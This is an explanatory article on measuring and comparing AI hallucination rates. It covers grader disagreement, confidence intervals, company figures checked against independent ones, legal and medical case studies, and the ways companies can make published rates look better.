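Some judges flag far more responses than others do. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five judges grade 200 responses from each of two small models acting as dental hygiene coaches. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39% of the responses from Qwen3-8B as hallucinations. The gaps between the two models' rates imply that Granite-4.2-30B flagged no more than 7% of the same responses. For 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags, at least one other judge agreed. The rest could be false alarms or real errors that the other four missed. Although their rates differed widely, all five judges flagged Qwen3-8B more often than the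 other model. For four of them, the difference between the two models was small enough to be due to chance.

Two judges can also catch the same share of errors but report different totals. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for a biography of himself, marked the false statements and gave five judges a list of them to look for. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both found 87.5% of the errors, but 99% of Gemini's flags were correct, compared with 65% of GPT-5.2's. For every 100 real errors, Gemini would report about 89 and GPT-5.2 about 135, including false alarms.

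All these comparisons treat the human grade as the truth, which is doubtful for hard claims. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts working alone were right about only 60.8% of the claims they checked from AI research reports. They did much better when they could review an AI agent's verdict and reasoning. Expert graders for *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, agreed with each other only moderately. Fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had labeled false and the experts had labeled true. In 60% of cases, they found that the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. If human labels contain mistakes like this, a calibration set will make the judge look worse than it is, and the correction will subtract too many false alarms.

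*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) divides the error in a benchmark score into components, one of which comes from a judge treating some models differently from others. It shows that only adding judges, not questions, reduces this component.

### Sampling error

A longer test does reduce sampling error, which comes from the luck of which questions are in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to measure this for language models, using standard statistics that most developers had ignored. If a model gets a share p of n unrelated questions wrong, the standard error of that share is

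SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error. For a rate of 5% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The relevant n is the denominator of the published rate. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 3,000 questions in version 1.1 of *AA-Omniscience* once. Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of them wrong, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Wrong answers made up about 57% of its non-correct responses, but there were only about 630 of those, so the margin for that rate is almost 4 points.

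Related questions widen the interval because they provide less independent information. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. Miller found that the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, tripled once he allowed for the grouping. Tripling the 1.4-point margin in the 5% example would make it about 4 points. Claims from the same answer are related in the same way. The study of Epic's hospital tool found a rate of 11.79% across 40,452 claims. The margin would be only 0.3 points if those claims were independent, but they came from 671 summaries, so the real margin is probably several times larger.

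When two models answer the same questions, a tester can be more precise about the difference between them than about either rate. Suppose they get 5% and 7% of 1,000 questions wrong. Treated as separate tests, they differ by 2 points with a margin of error of 2.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question reduces the margin to 1.5 points, which is less than the difference. Outsiders can do this only if the publisher releases the results for each question.

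Readers should also check whether a "±" gives a standard error or a 95% margin. The margin is about twice as wide, so "5% ± 0.7" and "5% ± 1.4" can describe the same result. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post on AI evaluation, says that most published error bars are not clearly labeled. It also cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks used any statistical test.

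The usual formula is unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model makes one error in 50 answers, the formula gives 2% plus or minus 3.9 points, a range that includes negative rates. An exact method gives about 0.05% to 10.6%.

### When a test finds no errors

With zero errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never hallucinates. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result too surprising. If the rate is p, the probability of n independent answers without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

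p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 answers without an error, the true rate could still be 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. An advertised rate of less than 1 in 100,000 would need about 300,000 answers in a row without an error.

Thirteen of the models Monperrus tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, made no errors in his biography. He concludes that "zero-hallucination is achievable", which is true of that one answer. If a biography contained 30 independent claims, a clean result would still be consistent with an error rate as high as about 10% per claim. GPT-5 nano ties with GPT-5 on his list, but a test this short can't show that they are equally reliable.

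The rule holds only if the grader catches every hallucination. If the judge catches 90% of them, the limit rises to about 3.3/n. If it catches 9.3%, as the GPT judges did in the mental health study, the limit is about 32/n, so a model with a true rate of 3% could still produce 1,000 answers without a flag.

### These questions or others like them

A hallucination rate can describe how often a model hallucinates on the exact questions in a test or how often it would on the larger set of questions they represent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for accuracy in a February 2026 report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The agency's summary, *New Report*, calls the two benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

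The best estimate of both is usually about the same, the average over the questions in the test. The uncertainty differs. For the exact questions, the only source of chance is that the model may answer differently on another run, and repeating the test enough times removes it. For the wider set, the tester might also have drawn easier or harder questions, and no number of repeats removes that. If each of n questions is asked K times, the variance of the average is

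(B + W/K) / n

where B is how much the error rate varies between questions and W is how much the results vary within a question from run to run. For the exact questions, B drops out.

The canal model got 90 of its 1,000 questions wrong in every round and another 200 wrong about 30% of the time. If each of those 200 has the same 30% chance of error, B is 0.0855 and W is 0.042. The 95% margins around its 15% rate are then as follows.

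| What the rate describes | One round | Ten rounds | Unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 questions | ±1.3 points | ±0.4 points | 0 |
| The wider set of questions | ±2.2 points | ±1.9 points | ±1.8 points |

Asking the same questions ten times makes the rate on those questions much more precise but does little to improve the estimate for the wider set of questions. To improve that estimate, the tester should spend the money on new questions. NIST analyzed 22 leading models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly on the exact questions in a test without differing significantly on the wider set.

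NIST also demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model, a method that can narrow the second kind of interval. It gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both together from all the results. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer is the ability minus the difficulty. The tester assumes that the difficulties follow a particular distribution, often a bell curve, and uses it to calculate how the language model would do on new questions from the same source. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the method gave rates similar to those from a plain average, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on the assumptions being right, which the method offers some ways to check.

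Even the wider interval applies only to questions like those in the test. For example, an interval around a model's rate on the FACTS memory test applies only to questions that would pass that test's difficulty filter, and most questions people ask a chatbot probably would not.

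## Checking a company's figure against an independent one

An AI company can test its model on questions from real conversations, which outside testers cannot see. It also decides which results to publish and how much to reveal about the test. When its figure differs from an independent one, the choices described so far often explain much of the difference.

### What the companies publish

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists this test under "Alignment", beside tests of whether the model stays within its permissions. It also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate claims about what it can do. This may well be the same test, since 12.2%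 is 2.9 times 4.2%. If so, the 4.2% would include a false claim to have opened a file, but not factual errors such as a wrong date for a canal.

The figure also changed on launch day. Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found 4.2% for Astra in the early afternoon and 2% by 5:20 p.m., while Sol's rate fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the next evening, both were back at their original values. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and versions of a model. That variation would be as large as Astra's rate. OpenAI printed no margin of error beside the 4.2%, and outsiders can't calculate one because, as Reuel and Hardy pointed out, the system card omits the number of test items.

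OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a different hallucination test. OpenAI reran ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measured how often a new reply contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol, and warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The description omits the number of conversations, whether search was on and how OpenAI graded replies that declined to answer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, covers the same kind of test.

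Choosing questions that earlier models got wrong favors the newer model. Suppose the tester in the canal example keeps only the 150 questions that the model got wrong in one round. The model always gets 90 of these wrong, and it gets each of the other 60 wrong 30% of the time. Asked all 150 again, it will miss about 108, or 72%. A second model that is equally accurate overall, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, will miss only about 15%. Real models share many mistakes, so the advantage is smaller in practice. How much this selection helped Astra depends on how many of the flagged errors were Sol's.

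OpenAI sometimes publishes only a relative figure. According to DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, the updated Sol's responses to financial, medical and legal prompts were about 68% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant's. That could be a fall from 25% to 8% or from 1% to 0.3%.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was correct on 60.1% of questions and unsure on 12.9% in a closed-book test called 100Q-Hard. If all its other answers were wrong, its hallucination rate was 27% per question, 31% per attempt and 68% per non-correct response. If the set has only 100 questions, as its name suggests, the margin of error on the 27% is almost 9 percentage points.

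Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. Artificial Analysis found much the same change between two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic also discloses that Mythos 5.1 more often follows system prompts that ask it to state low-harm falsehoods. An ordinary factual test would miss these falsehoods because its prompt doesn't ask the model to lie.

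Google's model cards mostly report how often a model is right. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google reported an accuracy of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short closed-book questions. The other 27.9% combines wrong answers and abstentions. Mythos Preview scored 70.2% on the same test, but with 1,000 questions a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Google's researchers do separate wrong answers from abstentions in the FACTS results, where Gemini 3 Pro, answering from memory, gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions.

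Companies also choose which rivals to include in a comparison. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) examined the 19-row table of results in Google's launch post for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon led outright on 13 rows, and Google had produced Argon's scores itself on ten of the 19. On one outside index, Argon's closest rival was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Google had left out of its chart.

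xAI published a hallucination rate for Grok 4.1, also from November 2025. On a sample of real information-seeking questions, with search on and extended reasoning off, the rate was 4.22%, down from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast. By coincidence, Grok 4 Fast also gave 12 wrong answers per 100 questions on the FACTS search test. The matching numbers don't confirm each other, because Google's researchers had filtered their questions for difficulty and xAI had sampled its own from ordinary use. xAI's model cards also include a "dishonesty rate" from a test called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states to be true. A model can score well on that test and still be sincerely wrong.

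### Two models side by side

The table sets OpenAI's figures for two models beside independent ones. Those for GPT-5.2 come from its system card, as reported by Aigazine.

| Model | Tester | Questions | What the percentage counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Internal benchmark | Probably false claims about its own abilities | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Artificial Analysis | Hard closed-book questions | Wrong answers, out of all questions | about 19% |
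| GPT-6 Astra | Artificial Analysis | The same | Wrong answers, out of non-correct responses | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Prompts modeled on ChatGPT use | Incorrect claims | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | The same | Responses with a major error | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2, search on | Fan and colleagues | Hard questions in four fields | Mostly claims that fail a check against the cited source | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2, search off | Fan and colleagues | The same | The same | 53.8% |

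For Astra, the tests probably measure different things. A model can describe its own abilities accurately and still be wrong about 19% of obscure facts, so the 4.2% and 19% figures need not agree. But a buyer who saw "hallucination" beside 4.2% might easily have mistaken it for a rate of factual error.

The GPT-5.2 figures are more comparable. OpenAI said in announcing the model that search was on and reasoning effort was at its maximum, so the best comparison is between 0.8% and 38.2%. Both are largely rates per claim, so the unit explains little of the difference.

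The definition of an error explains much more of the difference between the two figures. With search on, most of the claims that failed Fan and colleagues' check cited a real source that did not fully support them. OpenAI's grader checked for factual errors, so it would probably have passed many of these claims. On research questions, only 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims had a false or faulty reference.

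Even 6.4% is eight times OpenAI's rate. Fan and colleagues' specialized questions and follow-ups could both raise the rate. The graders were also different models with different instructions. Nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the questions and how much from the graders without running both graders on both sets of answers, and only OpenAI has its own set.

Two figures from the same company can also differ like this. In OpenAI's earlier chart, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses had a major incorrect claim, but in the system card for GPT-5.2, the figure for GPT-5 Thinking is 7.3%. The prompts, grader or search tools may have changed in between. OpenAI cautions readers in the Astra card against comparing its safety scores across cards for similar reasons.

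User complaints can show where a test is needed, but they aren't a rate. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, developers reported more hallucinations despite its strong official scores, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). People who find an error are more likely to post about it, and nobody knows how many answers they read without finding one.

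### What only a company can measure

Still, only the company can estimate how often users see a wrong answer, because it alone has the logs showing what they ask and how often. It can sample conversations in proportion to use, or take extra samples from subjects such as medicine and weight the results to match actual use. It can also test the whole product, with the system prompt and search tools that customers get.

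For someone who asks ChatGPT everyday questions, OpenAI's 5.8% of responses is therefore probably a better guide to GPT-5.2 than Fan and colleagues' 38.2%, if the grader was sound. For a lawyer who relies on citations, the independent test is closer to the work. Users' logs are private, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's figure by asking for the data. But a company could publish the sampling method, the number of conversations, the grading instructions and the grader's error rates without exposing anyone.

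Launch figures also go out of date as companies update their products. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* reported that OpenAI had created a Safety Evaluations Hub for this reason and planned to keep publishing hallucination rates there.

### Fewer than one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sold hospitals a system that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure.

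In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Paxton's office alleged that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about how safe the product was. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. It paid no penalty, and no court ruled on whether the figure was right.

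The settlement runs for five years. Whenever Pieces uses a metric to advertise its generative AI, it must either define the metric and explain how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its claims in line with the auditor's findings. It must not mislead customers about how accurate its products are or how it tests them, and it must disclose any financial ties to anyone who endorses its products. It must also tell customers about the data and models behind each product, the product's intended use and known limitations, and how misuse could harm patients.

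By the 3/n rule, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent outputs without a severe error to support its claim with 95% confidence. A single error would raise the requirement to about 474,000. At two minutes per output, a clinician would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to check 300,000 outputs against patients' records. A judge model could check them instead, but the tester would then have to show that it missed almost no severe errors.

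The words "critical" and "severe" matter as much as the sample size, because a product could have many minor hallucinations and very few severe ones. A high overall rate therefore wouldn't refute the company's claim. A hospital would also need to know whether the figure was per 100,000 summaries or per 100,000 claims. With 60 claims per summary, as in the study of Epic's tool, one severe error per 100,000 claims is about one in every 1,700 summaries. The disclosures in the settlement would clarify what the severity terms mean and what the rate is out of, but the rate could still be wrong.

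### Legal research without hallucinations

Some sellers of legal research tools advertised that their products did not hallucinate. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, told customers that its CoCounsel assistant did not make up facts. The tools retrieve cases and statutes from a legal database before they answer, which should reduce hallucinations.

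In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three of these tools, and GPT-4 without a legal database, in a paper called *Hallucination-Free?* They wrote 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. Some questions asked about the law of a particular place or time, and others contained a false premise. One asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, which legalized same-sex marriage across the United States, when she had actually joined the majority. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added more false information.

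They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or gave no source for its main point. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers, so it is close to a rate per attempt.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
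| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | 17% | about 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

The first two tools have the same hallucination rate per question, but a lawyer would much prefer Lexis+ AI, which gave more than three times as many accurate answers. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points on Lexis+ AI's 17% and 6.5 points on Westlaw's 33%, so Westlaw's result is clearly worse.

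The first version of the paper tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool, because the company had not given the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. The company objected that they had tested the wrong product, since Ask Practical Law AI draws on a narrower library of practical guidance. It then gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

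Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests, based on how customers used the product, showed about 90% accuracy. The questions could explain part of the gap between that figure and Stanford's 42%, because Stanford's included trick questions that may be rare in practice. Grading could explain more of it, because some tests count a correct but poorly sourced answer as accurate and others don't. Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

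LexisNexis had a narrower defense because its claim covered linked citations. A link can lead to a real case even when the answer misdescribes that case, so the claim could be literally true of a tool that hallucinated on one question in six.

Later tests found better results, though mostly for other products. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and lawyers who worked without AI. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results can't show whether the tools in the Stanford test had improved.

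In a randomized trial, also from 2025, Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students realistic assignments. Work done with Vincent AI, a tool that searches legal sources, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with OpenAI's o1-preview contained more. The trial counted hallucinations in the work students handed in after they had a chance to correct the tool's mistakes, which is closer to what a client would receive.

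### Claims that regulators have challenged

In the United States, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule and has applied it to claims about the accuracy of AI products, though the two cases here did not involve hallucination rates.

Workado advertised its tool as detecting AI-written text with 98% accuracy. In a complaint announced in April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, hardly better than a coin toss. According to the FTC, the company had promoted the tool for many kinds of text, but the model had been trained only on academic writing. The resulting order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for its accuracy claims when it makes them, and to keep that evidence.

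DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed in September 2024 to pay $193,000, and the final order bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

A hallucination rate is also an objective claim, so the same principle should apply. Workado's case suggests that a true result from one kind of text is no defense if the advertisement implies that the result holds for other kinds.

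### Who pays the testers

An independent tester has no model of its own to promote, but it may have other interests. Vectara can sell more of its detection software if customers think hallucinations are common, though this gives it little reason to favor one AI company over another. By contrast, a tester that sells services to the companies it ranks could lose a customer by publishing an unflattering result.

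Artificial Analysis sells research subscriptions to businesses and private testing to AI companies. It also works with companies on some of its public tests. For example, it built the current version of its legal benchmark with Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms and supplied the benchmark's 120 private tasks. The test gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. That strict rule is useful, but Harvey may know better than its competitors what the test rewards because it helped write it.

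Who funds a benchmark can matter even when nobody changes a score. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, the research group that built it, disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. The score may have been fair, but readers who thought the test was independent of OpenAI lacked a fact they needed to judge it.

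Vendors can also influence a test by withdrawing from it. LexisNexis withdrew from an earlier Vals AI comparison before publication, so buyers could not tell from the final table how LexisNexis's product had done. Even an automated audit can have a conflict of interest. The Stochastic Parrot's article on Google's chart used Claude Opus 5, a model from one of Google's main rivals, as the judge.

These interests don't mean that any of the results are wrong. Publishing the questions and per-question results lets someone with different interests repeat the work, which is better protection than a promise of independence. If the questions have to stay private, readers need to know who paid for the test, who saw the questions and whether any company could withdraw its results.

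### Questions for any published figure

1. What did the tester count as a hallucination, and did a true statement with a bad citation qualify?
2. What is the total: claims, responses, questions, attempts or non-correct responses?
3. How often did the model decline to answer, and how often was it right?
4. Where did the questions come from, and did anyone select them because other models had failed?
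5. Which configuration did the tester run, on what date, and can customers use it?
6. Who or what graded the answers, and how often does that grader make mistakes?
7. How many independent questions or responses are behind the figure, and what is the margin of error?
8. Who paid for the test, and could any company see the questions or withdraw its result?

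## How a published rate can be gamed and what limits it

A hospital that bought Pieces' software had no practical way to check 300,000 summaries, so it had to rely on the advertised rate. Once a low rate helps sell products or satisfy a regulator, companies have a reason to lower theirs, and making the model more truthful may be the slowest way to do that. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of a popular AI ranking, cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

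A published rate can be misleadingly low even when nobody cheats. A developer that tries ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest rate may believe it has picked the most truthful version, even if part of the difference was luck.

### Answering less

The easiest way to lower a rate is to answer fewer questions. Suppose the company behind the canal model adds a filter that declines half of the questions the model would have attempted, picked at random. The model used to give 600 right answers and 150 wrong ones, and now it gives 300 and 75. The rate of wrong answers per question asked has halved, but one in five of the answers it gives is still wrong.

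| Behavior | Right | Wrong | Partial | Declined | Rate per question | Rate per attempt | Rate per non-correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 150 | 0 | 250 | 15% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Declines half its attempts at random | 300 | 75 | 0 | 625 | 7.5% | 20% | 10.7% |
| Gives vague answers to half its attempts | 300 | 75 | 375 | 250 | 7.5% | 10% | 10.7% |

Users lose 300 right answers to avoid 75 wrong ones. No company would decline questions at random, but a rule against answering any question about medication has the same effect if the model is no worse on medication than on other subjects. Readers can detect such a filter because it leaves the rate per attempt unchanged. If the model declined when it was unsure, its rate per attempt would fall, because it would withdraw mostly doubtful answers.

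The last row of the table shows what happens if the model is vague instead. Asked when the Aldermoor Canal opened, it replies "in the late eighteenth century", which is true but not very useful. *AA-Omniscience* would grade this answer as partially correct, so it would count as an attempt but not as an error. Vagueness therefore lowers even the rate per attempt, while coverage stays at 75%. The only sign of a problem is the drop in accuracy from 60% to 30%.

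Hedging can have a similar effect. Under Norman and colleagues' definition, "the canal may have opened in 1796" isn't a hallucination, because the model qualified it. Hedges help users when they mark the claims to doubt, but not when a model puts "may" in every sentence. A tester can grade the hedged claims too and check whether they are wrong more often than the unhedged ones.

Shorter answers lower the share of answers that contain an error. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 5 lowers that share from 18% to about 5%, but someone who needs all 20 facts should still expect as many errors as before. Publishing the rate per claim or the average number of claims per answer would make this visible. Shorter answers could even raise the rate per claim, since Giskard found that instructions to be brief made most models it tested less reliable.

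### Learning the test

A model that has trained on a test's questions and answers will get a lower hallucination rate on that test, but may be no better on anything else. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where test questions circulate. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of the problem. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that leaked questions inflate scores more when there are more of them and when the model is larger.

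Training on similar questions is harder to detect, because the model never sees the test itself. Singh and colleagues measured the effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. Then they compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

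| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena, which runs the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model, so the result is weak evidence about the Arena, where people vote on new questions. That is a fair objection, but most hallucination tests are also fixed and use judge models. Some Arena questions also repeat. In the Arena traffic that Singh and colleagues received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

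Better results on ArenaHard may also be a real gain for people who ask the kind of questions it contains. They become a problem when a company presents them as evidence of a general improvement.

### Testing one model and releasing another

A company can also test a configuration that its customers don't get. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena, which puzzled users who found it worse than lower-ranked models. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users had.

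The same thing could easily happen with a hallucination rate if a company tested with search on and reasoning at maximum while its free users got neither. In Fan and colleagues' test, search alone halved the average rate for Claude 4.5 Opus. The published figure would be accurate for the configuration tested, and a customer would find the difference only by repeating the test on the product.

### Reporting the best of many results

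Because results vary by chance, a company can run a test several times and publish the lowest rate. If the canal model answers the same 1,000 questions ten times, its lowest rate will be about 14%, against a true average of 15%. The gap grows as tests get smaller. If the company instead runs ten tests of 100 different questions each, the lowest result will average just under 10%. Readers can't detect this selection from a single published figure, but a rate chosen this way tends to rise when somebody runs the test again.

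The best-documented case of companies choosing which scores to publish comes from the Arena, which ranks models by votes for preferred answers, not by hallucination rate. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there in the month before it released Llama 4, and that companies could withdraw a variant without publishing its score. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had entered its own models on the Arena.

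They also tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. LMArena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulation, which put the gain from private testing at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. It said the size of the gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000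 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in.

Even 11 points can matter where the ranking is crowded, as four models fell within the 17 points between Cohere's identical copies. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the Arena's first response, on social media, didn't address the issue he found most interesting, that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the best score. In its longer reply, LMArena said that any company could test several variants, under a policy public since March 2024. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publishing every score permanently and limiting private variants to perhaps three at a time.

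Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what a company can gain by testing many and publishing the best result. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants give about as many chances of a lucky score as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how alike they are. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbors on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by accuracy. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even without hidden selection. Such selection can therefore easily change the order of close rivals, but readers had little reason to trust that order anyway.

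Selection is partly luck, but some variants are better than others, and LMArena argues that helping companies find them is good. A developer can keep this benefit and remove the luck from the published rate by choosing a variant on one set of questions and publishing its rate on another.

Companies can also choose which test results to publish. Digital Applied (2026) noted that Google's launch material for Gemini 3.5 Flash did not mention the model's 61% hallucination rate on *AA-Omniscience*. But that rate was 31 percentage points lower than its predecessor's, so leaving it out doesn't show that Google was hiding a decline in performance.

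### How much of this happens

No study has measured how often companies game hallucination rates specifically, but some evidence suggests they don't do it much. A company could get a very low rate on *AA-Omniscience* by making its model decline almost every question. Yet GPT-5.5's rate was 86%, and the rate for Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader on net score, is about 57%. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently haven't prioritized a low rate over correct answers.

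In version 1.1, 86 models' net scores on the public questions closely matched their net scores on the private ones, with a correlation of 0.991. Artificial Analysis found that models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This also suggests that training on the public questions was not widespread, since it should have raised models' scores on them.

This result offers only limited reassurance, because Artificial Analysis released the public questions with version 1.1 and the models in the comparison had had little chance to train on them. But the comparison provides a baseline, because the public questions were chosen to match the private set. If a model released next year scores 15 points higher on the public set than on the private set, the likely explanation will be that it was trained on the public questions.

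An average over 86 models could also hide one model's inflated score. If one model had gained 20 points on the public questions, the average difference would have moved by less than a quarter of a point, so a reader has to compare each model's two scores.

Training on leaked private questions would leave a gap in the other direction, with higher scores on the private set. Most other ways to game the rate would leave no gap, because they would lower the hallucination rate on both sets about equally. These include training on similar questions, using a filter that declines half of all questions, testing a special configuration, and picking the best of ten variants.

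### Private questions and new questions

Testers have responded mainly by keeping more questions private. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a safety test with 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 private ones for the official result. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests in its Intelligence Index to 40% in September 2026, saying this was to prevent gaming. By late October, tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the index.

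Test questions can't be kept entirely private if a model runs only on its owner's servers, because the tester has to send every question there and the owner could keep a copy. Trask and colleagues note that testers have long relied on contracts and on companies' promises not to log the questions, and that the questions could still end up in training data by accident. Readers also can't check secret questions for mistakes or judge whether they resemble the ones they would ask.

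A tester can limit leaks by regularly replacing the questions, but this makes results hard to compare over time, as happened with Argon's rate when *AA-Omniscience* moved from version 1 to version 1.1. The Intelligence Index has the same problem. Between versions 4.3 and 5, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis had added or revised five of the nine tests, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight developers had fallen behind. The new tests may be harder for open-weight models, or may have removed an advantage they had from public questions. The gap was widest on two tests that Artificial Analysis doesn't describe as private, so difficulty probably explains more of it.

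For this reason, Artificial Analysis held back changes to the test while companies were launching major models. It also publishes models' net scores on both versions of *AA-Omniscience*, so readers can tell a change in the test from a change in a model. This works only for models that the tester can still run. Another option is to replace a fifth of the questions each time and compare models on the rest, but those older questions are the most likely to have leaked.

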